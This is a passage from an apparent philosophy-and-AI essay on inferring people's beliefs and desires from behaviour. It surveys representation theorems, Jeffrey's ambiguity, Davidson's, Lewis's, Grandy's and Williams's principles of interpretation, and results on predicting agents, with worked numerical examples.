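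The score therefore does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. We cannot deduce from Martin's behaviour that people mostly want what they are good at getting, because he might be one of those who are bad at getting what matters most to them. But the score is the kind of brief, general normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped others would find, since it excludes the degenerate pairs without a separate ruling on each human bias. However, it does worst with the wishes people most need help with.

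### What a learner's choices reveal

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, so researchers have since asked how much an observer can recover by assuming a little. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A predictor sees which films the person chooses but not how much they enjoy them.

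In one version, the predictor assumes only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. This is enough to identify what is best for them. At each step, the predictor can guess that all the reward lies in whatever the person did last. If the learner's total shortfall after *T* steps is at most *f*(*T*), a helper that acts on these guesses falls short by at most 1 + *f*(*T*). The guess is adequate here even though it is a version of *R*π, the degenerate reward for doing whatever one does.

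The predictor can learn little else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the whole reward function, there are some no-regret learners for whom the predictor's total error grows in proportion to *T*, so its average error never disappears. For example, someone who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them, and a helper that could no longer offer thrillers would need to know which.

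The predictor can learn more with a stronger assumption about the planner. Suppose the person's choices approach Boltzmann rationality, with a known β, as their estimates of the rewards improve. The predictor can then recover the rewards themselves from how often the person chooses each option, provided that the sum of the rewards is also known. For example, it can use how often the person watches comedies to calculate how much worse they are than the alternative. If the person watches them for some other reason, such as to please a friend, this calculation will be wrong.

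Armstrong and Mindermann's planner also combines a person's false beliefs with their other errors. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats such beliefs explicitly by examining which models of the world are consistent with an agent's past behaviour, and what the agent might do in new circumstances under each model.

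## Why choices do not separate beliefs from desires

It would be hard to infer people's desires from their behaviour even if they never made errors. Suppose Ruth never forgets anything and always picks the option she expects to be best, and an observer knows all her preferences. Very different combinations of belief and desire could still produce those preferences. Potential shaping makes a rational person's rewards ambiguous even when the observer knows that her beliefs are accurate. If the observer does not know this, her beliefs are ambiguous too.

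### What a representation theorem offers an interpreter

A *representation theorem* starts from axioms about preference, such as that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If a person obeys all the axioms, there are probabilities (how likely she thinks each outcome is) and utilities (how much she wants it) on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A companion uniqueness theorem limits how much those numbers can vary while still fitting all her preferences.

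This seems to give an interpreter a way to separate belief from desire. He would:

1. infer Ruth's preferences from what she chooses;
2. check that her preferences obey the axioms;
3. calculate the probabilities and utilities that produce them.

If having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than having preferences that fit them, an interpreter who completes all three steps cannot be wrong. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider this the best argument that radical interpretation is possible, and attribute it to both Davidson and Lewis. They reply that no existing theorem can support it. They assume there is often a fact about which of two things a person thinks is more likely, so a method that leaves such facts open does not establish what she believes.

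### One set of preferences, many sets of beliefs

Davidson and Lewis both had in mind Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem. As a formula, Jeffrey's weighted average for the value of a proposition *X* is

*V*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*w*)*u*(*w*) / Σ *p*(*w*),

where both sums run over the ways *w* in which *X* could be true, and *p* and *u* are the person's probabilities and utilities.

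Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Ruth gives these probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and utilities of 2, 0 and −2. Now multiply each probability by (1 + 0.25 × utility), and divide each utility by the same factor:

| Weather | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility | Probability × utility, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.6 |
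| Cloud | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.3 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 | −0.6 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, but they describe a more hopeful woman. The original Ruth thinks cloud likelier than sun, and sun and rain equally likely. The hopeful Ruth thinks sun likelier than cloud and three times as likely as rain, though she hates rain twice as much. Yet both would rank every combination of outcomes in the same order:

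| What Ruth might learn | Value to the original Ruth | Value to the hopeful Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| It will be sunny | 2 | 1.33 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Cloudy | 0 | 0 |
| Sunny or rainy | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | −0.86 | −1.09 |
| Rainy | −2 | −4 |

The change leaves the numerator of Jeffrey's formula as it was and adds a quarter of it to the denominator, so a proposition that was worth *V* is now worth *V* / (1 + 0.25*V*). Within the range of Ruth's utilities, the new value rises whenever *V* rises, so the order of her preferences never changes. Those preferences fix only the products of probability and utility, just as the forgotten umbrella fixed only the product of how likely rain was and how much she minded it.

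Any number *c* between −0.5 and 0.5 would work as well as 0.25, because all the new probabilities would stay above zero. Ruth's probability for sun could therefore be anything strictly between 0 and 0.6. If *c* is greater than one sixth, she thinks sun is more likely than cloud. Every rival account of her preferences has this form, apart from the choice of scale and zero point for utility.

The difference matters to a helper who has better information than Ruth. Suppose she is planning a garden party and values an indoor party at 0, the same as an outdoor party under cloud. The helper has a reliable forecast of 50 per cent sun, 20 per cent cloud and 30 per cent rain. With the original utilities, an outdoor party is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so the helper should keep it outdoors. With the hopeful Ruth's utilities, it is worth 0.5 × 1.33 − 0.3 × 4, or about −0.53, so the helper should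 move it indoors.

Davidson's interpreter has a further problem because he relies on knowing which sentences Ruth holds true. Suppose she holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above 0.5. With *c* at 0.4, her probability for sun is 0.54, so she holds "It will be sunny" true, but with *c* at 0 she does not. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the interpreter then has no settled data to which he can apply the principle of charity.

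They overstate how far the problem spreads. In their example, Karla considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. They argue that an observer cannot tell from her preferences which she thinks more likely, and that the same is true of almost any two independent propositions that are neither neutral to her nor nearly impossible. But the transformation multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so it cannot reverse their order. If Karla cares about her career and not about snow, an observer can tell from her preferences which proposition she thinks more likely. The ambiguity affects comparisons between things she values differently, and it consists of one unknown number, *c*. An observer who knew Ruth's probability for sun could calculate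 *c*, and from it all her other probabilities.

The ambiguity would also vanish if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Ruth, because then only *c* = 0 would keep every probability positive. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited. Unlimited utilities lead to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game with an ever-doubling prize is worth more than any finite sum. It would also be odd if only people with unlimited desires could have beliefs.

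### The trilemma

Other theorems do yield a single set of probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter still faces a *trilemma*: any theorem he uses will underdetermine beliefs, as Jeffrey's does, impose conditions that no real agent meets, or need information that behaviour cannot supply.

The statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities in 1954 by assuming much more about preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and a person has preferences among all such acts. If Ruth prefers a bet that wins her a prize if it is sunny to one that wins her the same prize if it is cloudy, she must think sun is more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in either weather. Savage therefore included *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state, with the same desirability.

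Many constant acts are impossible. A more recent version of the theorem, by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, needs only two of them, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. Someone who believes that a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives another 200,000 years. No one could face that choice. If decision theory is an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires, people without preferences about such acts would have no beliefs or desires.

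An interpreter who uses Savage's theory also has to decide which states, acts and consequences to put into the model, and Ruth may not divide up her options in the same way. The theory therefore requires too much of Ruth and also needs information that her behaviour does not provide.

The philosopher James Joyce kept Jeffrey's weaker axioms and added to the person's preference ranking a second ranking of propositions by how confident she is in them. Together the two rankings determine her probabilities. But the confidence ranking is an extra fact about her mind, which Joyce did not try to derive from preference. An interpreter who could observe it directly would already know much of what he was trying to find out.

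Richard Bradley instead added preferences between conditionals. A diner might rather learn that there will be white wine if there is chicken than that there will be beer if there is beef. An experimenter can offer a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see how to offer a choice between the two conditionals. Davidson's method uses preferences between sentences, which can include conditionals. But the "if" in Bradley's theorem is not truth-functional, so Davidson's interpreter cannot identify it by starting from "not both". He could interpret it only after working out which sentences the speaker holds true, which requires Bradley's theorem.

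Theories that describe how people actually choose are no better for this purpose. Prospect theory, the best known, derives "decision weights" from choices but does not specify exactly which beliefs they correspond to. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson attribute all these failures to a general problem. Axioms weak enough for everyone with beliefs to satisfy seem too weak to determine what those beliefs are. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim to have ruled out a theory that is both weak enough and strong enough, but they see little reason to expect one.

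### Whether Lewis needed the theorems

Inferring preferences from choices is also unreliable. The philosopher Robert Williams described "bubble" interpretations, on which a person gives very little credence to anything beyond her immediate surroundings and does not care about it. On such an interpretation, Ruth posts a letter to her sister in Canada because she wants to see it drop into the box. She hardly believes that her sister will read it and would not mind if it went unread. A helper who accepted this interpretation would see no harm in burning the letter after Ruth left. Jeffrey's transformation preserves all of Ruth's preferences, whereas a bubble interpretation gives her very different ones and still fits what she does.

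In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott attacks the same step with a different example. Karl is cycling down a path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least to stop. A standard way to test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping is to ask what he would do if those were his only options. But if Karl found that he could not change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist could not either, and stop. Taking away an option gives him new evidence, so his choice may not reveal the preference he had before.

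Elliott uses this example to defend Lewis, arguing that Lewis never meant to infer preferences from behaviour and then calculate beliefs from them. Lewis called decision theory a systematic statement of common sense about persons, but in a letter he also called it "psychologically unrealistic". Elliott adds that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson confuse what a decision theory requires with what a theorem about it requires. To fit Jeffrey's theory, Karl's preferences need only be the sort that some probabilities and utilities would produce. The theorems use much stronger axioms, to make the proofs work or to guarantee a unique answer, and nothing in common sense suggests that Karl obeys them.

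Elliott finds three other resources in Lewis's work to use in place of the theorems. The first is how a person would act after receiving different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he saw a red nose. The second is the causal role that an inner state typically plays across people. The third is a set of limits on which beliefs and desires it makes sense to ascribe to anyone.

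This defence is right about Lewis, whose theory does not collapse merely because no real person has preferences about constant acts. It is less clear that the defence resolves Jeffrey's ambiguity, since evidence alone does not remove it. Suppose that Ruth hears the forecast for her garden party. The original Ruth adopts its figures of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The hopeful Ruth, updating by the rules of probability, arrives at about 68, 18 and 14 per cent. The outdoor party is then worth 0.4 to the original Ruth and 0.36 to the hopeful Ruth, so both leave the tables on the lawn. They would also make the same choice after any other evidence, because the transformation preserves preferences between more detailed propositions, including those that mention the evidence.

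The hopeful reading makes Ruth a strange judge of evidence, since she hears a reliable forecast of a 50 per cent chance of sun and concludes that the chance is 68 per cent. An interpreter can reject this reading only by assuming that people mostly form beliefs sensibly, which is one of Lewis's limits on content. The interpreter would need similar grounds to exclude the bubble interpretations. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that fit with causal roles alone would underdetermine content "very badly". Lewis later appealed to natural properties, which count against interpreting people as thinking in gerrymandered categories. This doesn't help with Jeffrey's ambiguity, because the original probabilities are no more natural than the hopeful ones.

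Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had anticipated an appeal to sensible belief. They object that an interpreter could not apply it without first knowing how Karla understood her evidence and what she believed before she received it. Elliott answers that Lewis did not need to settle these first, because experiences, beliefs, desires and options constrain one another, and the best interpretation is the one that fits them all together. That removes the circularity, but the interpretation then depends mostly on limits that Lewis only sketched. Those limits may not need to establish much, though, because for a person who obeyed Jeffrey's axioms, a single well-founded assumption about one belief, such as that Ruth trusts the forecast, would be enough to fix *c*.

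### Choices over time

Decisions with delayed effects add another unknown, which is how much a person cares about the future. Suppose that Ruth skips her yearly dental check-up. The visit would cost her 1 in nuisance. If she is rational, she will go only if γ × *q* × *w* is more than 1, where *q* is how likely she thinks it is that skipping the visit will give her toothache next year, *w* is how bad toothache would be for her, and the discount factor γ is how much next year counts for her compared with today. At least three explanations fit:

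| γ | *q* | *w* | Product | Why she stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | She thinks her teeth are fine |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | She hardly minds toothache |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | She cares little about next year |

If Ruth is wrong about her teeth, a helper should tell her so. If she hardly minds toothache, the helper should leave her alone. If she cares little about next year, the helper would have to decide whether to side with her as she is now or as she will be then.

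Rawat and Rust report a general result in economics that, without further assumptions, a person's choices do not jointly identify her discount factor, her rewards and her beliefs about what her actions lead to. Even when the discount factor and beliefs are known, the choices supply one number too few per state. With ten states and three actions, the shortfall is 10 numbers. It rises to 281 when the discount factor and beliefs are unknown, because the observer must also find the discount factor and 270 probabilities of moving from one state to another.

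Besides assuming rational expectations, researchers usually pick a discount factor in advance. But Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved in 2020 that choices reveal the discount factor if beliefs are accurate and rewards meet certain restrictions. Later work found that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both rewards and discount factors. Some predictions are also possible despite the ambiguity, because all the remaining explanations lead to them. None of these results would let a helper discover that Ruth was wrong about her teeth, because they either require accurate beliefs or leave beliefs undetermined.

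### What tennis players believe about their serves

A study of professional tennis servers shows how much an observer can learn about beliefs when the reward is known. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used volunteers' records of whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed the server's goal was to win the *service game*, the run of points that one player serves.

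Good servers vary their direction to stay unpredictable. If they do this optimally, every direction gives them the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise they would use the better one more. In one test, Anderson and colleagues rejected that equality for seven of ten pairings of famous players. They calculated that better choices of direction would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent if Djokovic did not adapt. Small advantages on each point add up, so a server whose chance of winning each point rises from 50 to 55 per cent wins 62.3 per cent of service games instead of half.

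To find out why players miss these gains, Anderson and colleagues looked for beliefs that would make the actual serves close to optimal. These beliefs depended on how far ahead they assumed the server was planning. In the data, Nadal won 78.6 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, the beliefs that best explain his serves imply only a 64.1 per cent chance of winning it. If he was planning only for the current point, they imply an 80.7 per cent chance. The researchers rejected whole-game planning for nearly every server because it implied that the servers were implausibly pessimistic. By their statistical criterion, planning for the current point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, planning for the current serve in three and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a model that did not assume optimal choice fitted best.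 The researchers attributed the missed gains more to mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses than to an inability to work out the best serve.

An observer can look up the goal of a game in its rules, which is impossible for most of what people do. Even in this case, the most favourable an observer could hope for, the researchers needed strong assumptions. Their model distinguishes 324 situations in a service game, so they had to describe each server's beliefs with a formula that had only 32 adjustable numbers. The estimates also had to fit what happened after each serve, so they do not come from choices alone. The goal they assumed may be slightly wrong too, because a server who wanted to stay unpredictable for the rest of the match might give up some advantage in the current game. The model would count that as a false belief.

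### Predicting an agent in new surroundings

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it chooses perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that the observer knows both of these things about an AI system, and also that the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer cannot see the system's *world model*, its picture of the causes behind those effects.

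One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the hospital where it learned, treatment 0 works for 40 patients in 100 and treatment 1 for 60, so it prefers treatment 1. Suppose that a hospital now uses the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level. The observer can reason as follows:

1. In the original hospital, 40 patients in 100 already had that blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all 40 of them and treatment 0 for 20.
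2. The other 60 had a different blood pressure. Nothing in the data reveals how the system expects them to respond once the drug has changed it.
3. The system may therefore expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere between 40 and 100 patients in 100, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20 and 80.

These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. In one world model that fits all the data, treatment 1 works for 80 patients in 100 and treatment 0 for 20. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 works for 40 and treatment 0 for 80, and the system would switch to treatment 0.

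The paper gives an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, the more often the new circumstances occurred in the old surroundings, the narrower the ranges become. If 90 patients in 100 had already had the new blood pressure, each range would be ten patients wide. Watching the system in several settings narrows the ranges further. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, they can't use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

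An observer cannot discover some of the system's beliefs, however much of its behaviour they watch. One example is whether the system believes its decisions are fair, where a common definition of fairness is that a decision would have turned out equally well for the same patient if the patient had belonged to another group. The system could believe its decisions are fair in this sense whatever it does, and no behaviour could establish that it believes they are even close to fair.

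All these limits apply when the observer can see what the system is trying to achieve. If the system has learned to pursue a different goal from the measured outcome, the observer can still infer limits on its choices by assuming that its goal and the measured outcome are closely related. In the medical example, the observer might assume that whenever the measured outcome is good, the system's own goal is at least 90 per cent likely to be met. Without an assumption like this, the observer cannot use the system's record to narrow down what it will choose in new surroundings.

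## The principle of humanity: interpreting others as we would be in their place

Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that other people are mostly right. The main alternative is to assume that they are mostly like us, and to ascribe to them the attitudes we would have in their place, including the mistaken ones. Richard Grandy named this the *principle of humanity* in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). He thought that we translate people's words to explain and predict what they do, and that we predict people by considering what we would do with their beliefs and desires. A translation that connects their beliefs and desires in ways we cannot follow is useless for this purpose, even if it makes all the beliefs true.

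In Grandy's example, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest with a real martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wants Paul to be right will take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy thinks it better to say that Paul means the man in front of him and is wrong. We can easily explain how Paul mistook the drink, but not how he could have known about the man in the garden.

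Philosophers proposed the principle of humanity, among other weaker versions of charity, after critics pointed out how often we rightly ascribe false beliefs to people. Jackman (2003) argues in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* that the original principle didn't need weakening, because it had a different purpose. That principle, proposed by Neil Wilson, was that a name refers to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If a hiker meets a bear, imagining ourselves in his place helps us work out that he is frightened and wants to get away, whereas Wilson's rule helps us work out what he means by "bear".

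Even as a rule about words, charity can seem to excuse too much. Suppose Ruth says "It's raining" whenever an air conditioner drips on her. We could make her right by taking her word "rain" to include the drips. Jackman replies that the rule should give more weight to the commitments a speaker holds more firmly. If Ruth would take back her remark on seeing the air conditioner but keep her belief that rain falls from clouds, she means what we mean by "rain" and was mistaken.

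The principle of humanity can help an interpreter choose between explanations of Martin's attitudes, which simplicity could not. On the sensible explanation, Martin wants to quit but gives in to a craving every evening. On the flipped one, he wants to smoke but throws his cigarettes away by mistake every morning. Most people have given in to a temptation, but hardly anyone can imagine throwing cigarettes away by mistake day after day, so an interpreter who follows Grandy will prefer the sensible explanation. He will find it harder to rule out that Martin changes his mind twice a day, since we can imagine doing that too. In both cases he relies on knowledge of people that he had before he met Martin, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies he must.

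### A shared way of learning and a shared set of values

Lewis included a similar idea in his 1974 theory. Four of its six principles concern language. For example, if a word in Karl's language means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should expect the same of other speakers. The other two, Rationalization and Charity, are enough to work out Karl's beliefs and desires. Lewis preferred to apply these two first, treating speech as another kind of behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. He thought Davidson relied too much on language and too little on what people do.

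The Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for his behaviour. What he does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all the things he could do. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movements, so the evidence includes how Karl's fingers move but not that he is signing a cheque, which already presupposes an intention.

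Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Here "ought" can only mean what Karl ought to believe and desire in our opinion. Lewis accepted this and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Applied crudely, the principle would give Karl the same beliefs and desires as ours. Lewis suggested an improved version with two conditions:

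- There is a single inductive method *M*, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that leads from our life history of evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's to roughly his.
- There is a single system of basic values *U*, the things wanted for their own sake, that leads from our beliefs to roughly our desires and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his.

Suppose Karl carries an umbrella on a cloudless morning. Unlike us, he doesn't know that his radio station replayed yesterday's forecast of rain by mistake. The crude version of charity favours attributing to him our own true belief that the day will be dry. We then have to explain the umbrella by attributing a suitable desire to him, perhaps for shade.

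The improved version instead attributes to Karl the belief we would form from his evidence. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and the station forecasts rain before 90 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Anyone who reasoned as we do from the forecast and these figures alone would put the chance of rain at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. The methods we share with Karl would not lead him from his evidence to our belief. If he also shares our dislike of getting wet, that is enough to explain the umbrella. A helper who accepted the crude interpretation would leave him with his umbrella, but one who accepted the improved version would tell him that the forecast was old.

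Davidson could also reach the second interpretation. Lewis quotes him as looking for a theory that finds Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but Davidson never required every belief to be true. He could accept one false belief in exchange for a better overall account of Karl. The improved principle involves no such trade-off, because a true belief that Karl had no way of acquiring would count against the interpretation.

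The conditions hold only roughly because upbringing affects how people reason and what they value. In Lewis's examples, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. Lewis wrote that we could build these effects into the principle if common sense told us exactly what they were. Otherwise, we have to ignore them and not apply the principle too strictly. Ignoring them can mislead a helper who sees Karl order raw eel. Karl may have grown up liking it, or he may share our distaste and believe that eel is good for his heart. The principle favours the second explanation because it leaves his basic values the same as ours, but the first is at least as likely.

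### Why fit is not enough

In later work, Lewis divided the task differently. *Principles of fit* require Karl's attitudes to match the causal roles of his inner states. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), for example, Lewis says that a state is a good candidate for being an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically causes the hand to go up. A state typically caused by round things may be the experience of seeing something round. Elliott adds that it is a worse candidate if it does not cause the beliefs and actions we would expect of someone who had seen something round.

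Lewis simplified the idea for beliefs and desires. An interpretation assigns a probability and a value to every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be. The interpretation fits if, after any evidence Karl might receive, he would do what has the highest expected value given those numbers. This test uses far more information than the 1974 principles did, since it includes what Karl would do after evidence he never receives.

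Lewis argued that even this leaves what Karl believes and wants wide open. Suppose Karl gives money to famine relief. In one possible world the money feeds people. In another a swindler burns it, and Karl never finds out. His evidence and his behaviour are the same in both. An interpreter can exchange the numbers attached to these two worlds:

| If Karl gives | Probability | Value | Probability after the swap | Value after the swap |
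|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money feeds people | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| A swindler burns it and Karl never finds out | 0.1 | −20 | 0.9 | 10 |

The expected value of giving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 both before and after the swap, so if keeping the money is worth 0 to Karl, he gives it away on either interpretation. But after the swap, he is almost sure that someone will burn the money and hopes they do.

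The general argument has three steps:

1. Group together all the worlds in which Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way.
2. Whether an interpretation fits depends only on the total probability of each group and the average value within it.
3. An interpreter can therefore exchange the numbers of any two worlds in the same group without affecting the fit.

Asking what Karl would do if he read about the swindler in the newspaper does not help. The worlds in which he reads about it belong to a different group, whose numbers the swap did not change. On the swapped interpretation he would still stop giving, since he wants the swindler to burn the money only if Karl never hears about it. Lewis called his simplifications "dire" because they leave out intentions, changes in basic values and limits on people's logical ability. He conjectured that a more realistic version would have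 the same problem.

Elliott compares this with temperature. Physical facts settle which things are hotter than others, but someone has to choose a zero and a unit before marking numbers on a thermometer. The comparison explains why something has to be added to fit, but it understates how much the choice of addition matters. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature, whereas a helper who accepted the swapped interpretation of Karl would act differently and look for a swindler.

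### The saucer of mud

*Principles of humanity*, the other half of Lewis's later theory, limit what an interpreter may ascribe to anyone, including which basic desires. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud, which would be unintelligible. A potter or a soil scientist could want a saucer of mud for some further purpose, but we could not make sense of someone who wanted it for no further reason and saw nothing good about it.

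Other limits concern what people find plausible before they have any evidence. They count against interpreting Karl as someone who has always expected the future to be unlike the past. There are also limits on which categories people think in. In Lewis's example, a person seems to want a long life, but her behaviour might fit equally well with wanting a long life if she was not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was. An interpreter should ascribe the simpler desire. The swapped Karl goes beyond these limits twice, by expecting swindlers without evidence and by wanting people to go hungry for no reason.

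Limits of this kind do not make people ideally rational. Lewis thought the standard theory of rational belief and choice described an ideal that would require enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people have to cut corners. He therefore took common sense to be a theory of imperfect, "near-enough" rationality. In a letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis explained that common sense first distinguishes more rational from less rational behaviour, and then predicts a modicum of the more rational kind. Ruth can forget her umbrella every day and still be rational enough to have beliefs and desires.

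This allows more kinds of error than Boltzmann rationality, which allows only random slips, but it is much less definite. To calculate how likely Ruth is to have forgotten her umbrella on a given morning, an engineer would need a statistical model of how people forget, which "near enough" does not provide.

### Making people as responsive to reasons as possible

Robert Williams, who described the bubble interpretations, proposes a more ambitious rule, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational overall. Rationality here includes both *structural* rationality, such as having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends, and *substantive* rationality, which is responding to the reasons there are for believing, wanting and doing things. Williams takes for granted some facts about what the person perceives and what she is doing with her body.

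On the bubble interpretation, Ruth neither expects her sister in Canada to read her letter nor cares whether she does. Nothing is structurally wrong with this. But if Ruth has had years of replies from Canada, she has excellent reasons to expect another, and she has reasons to care about her sister. The ordinary interpretation makes her responsive to these reasons, so it is better by Williams's rule.

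Williams's rule differs from Grandy's on common mistakes. Grandy's interpreter readily ascribes an error that most of us would make, such as the one about births in small and large hospitals. For Williams, ascribing such an error always counts somewhat against an interpretation, however common the error is. Karl's false belief about the rain does not count against an interpretation, because he responded correctly to a misleading forecast.

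Anandi Hattiangadi has raised a difficulty for Lewis's 1974 theory that also seems to apply to Williams's rule. As Elliott recounts, she compares interpretation to an election in which the voters are criteria for ranking the candidate interpretations. The criteria are how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence, how well his attitudes explain his behaviour, and how natural their contents are. The correct interpretation is supposed to be the best compromise between these rankings, but there may not be one.

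Ruth's missed dental check-up shows how this could happen under Williams's rule. Suppose her dentist has warned her that she will probably get toothache. Three explanations of why she stays at home each find a different fault in her:

| Explanation | Responds to her evidence? | Responds to reasons to avoid pain? | Responds to reasons to care about her future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks her teeth are fine | No | Yes | Yes |
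| She hardly minds toothache | Yes | No | Yes |
| She cares little about next year | Yes | Yes | No |

If each column counts equally, the explanations tie. To choose between them, an interpreter would have to know whether ignoring a dentist's warning is a worse failure of reason than not minding pain, and by how much. The rule of interpreting Ruth as being as responsive to reasons as possible does not supply these weights. He might learn more from how she behaves in other situations, such as whether she goes to the dentist after seeing an X-ray, but the rule was supposed to help where behaviour leaves the question open.

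Elliott defends Lewis by arguing that Hattiangadi treats the wrong criteria as voters. Evidence and behaviour are the two ends of a single causal role, so an interpreter has to consider them together. Lewis's later theory balances fit against humanity, and uses humanity mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. This leaves Lewis with much less to weigh. Williams cannot give the same answer, because his rule selects the most rational interpretation overall. But Lewis still needs weights when two interpretations fit equally well and each is odd in a different way. He expected some cases to have no single answer, and gave the example of a compulsive thief's confused desires.

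### People who want different things

Each of these views includes assumptions about what people value as well as how they reason:

| View | What the interpreter assumes about beliefs | What the interpreter assumes about values |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's charity | Mostly true | Mostly shared with the interpreter |
| Grandy's humanity | What we would believe in that person's place | Connected to beliefs and the world much as ours are |
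| Lewis in 1974 | A shared way of learning from evidence | A shared set of basic values |
| Lewis's later theory | Limits on what is plausible before any evidence | Limits on what anyone can want for its own sake |
| Williams | Responsive to reasons for belief | Responsive to reasons for wanting things |

These assumptions are easy to overlook when the person and the interpreter want similar things. Suppose instead that Edith has lived alone in a hut for twenty years and turns visitors away, a life her interpreter would hate. She may want solitude for its own sake, or she may value company as much as he does but believe that God has asked her to give it up.

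The 1974 principle favours the religious explanation, because that explanation requires only Edith's beliefs to differ from the interpreter's. He would have to relax the principle to accept that twenty years of solitude have changed what she values. The later theory handles her case better. If she lost her faith, she would stay in her hut if she wants solitude for its own sake, but would probably go back to town if she is obeying God. Fit takes account of what she would do, so it can decide between the explanations without humanity. The interpreter can also find a love of solitude intelligible without sharing it. But he may never see her faith tested. If he has only a record of her daily routine, he has to rely on his presumptions about what people want, which are least reliable for someone like Edith.

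An interpreter who follows Williams needs an opinion about whether solitude is worth wanting. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams explicitly combines radical interpretation with first-order normative assumptions, or assumptions about what is actually right or worthwhile. He uses them to explain why people with very different moral opinions can all be thinking about the same thing, moral wrongness. If Edith says it would be wrong to leave her hut, the interpreter can take her to disagree with him about what is wrong, rather than to have a different concept. But if the interpreter is the one mistaken about what is worthwhile, he will misapply the rule and may explain away desires that she is right to have.

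People can also have desires that most interpreters find unintelligible. Some people crave earth to eat, a condition called pica, and may be unable to give any further reason. Lewis's limits are presumptions that evidence can defeat. His example is "quaddition", an operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 for large ones. A pupil who has worked only with small numbers counts as adding by default. He could intend to quadd, but he would have to say or think something that made addition a poor interpretation. Similarly, before we accept that someone simply wants to eat earth, she has to give us evidence against every more ordinary explanation, which we wouldn't require of someone who craves chocolate.

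Lewis's view that we should interpret people through others of their kind could make this harder or easier. Suppose Edith is often in a brain state that makes most people seek company but doesn't have that effect on her. If we compare her with people in general, she counts as wanting company and failing to act on it. If we compare her with hermits, many of whom have brains that work as hers does, the same state may not be a desire for company. Lewis (1983) acknowledged in *Philosophical Papers* that it may be unclear which of the kinds a person belongs to is the right one, and that what the person wants is indeterminate to the extent that different choices give conflicting answers.

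## Modelling human error: what is gained and what a wrong model costs

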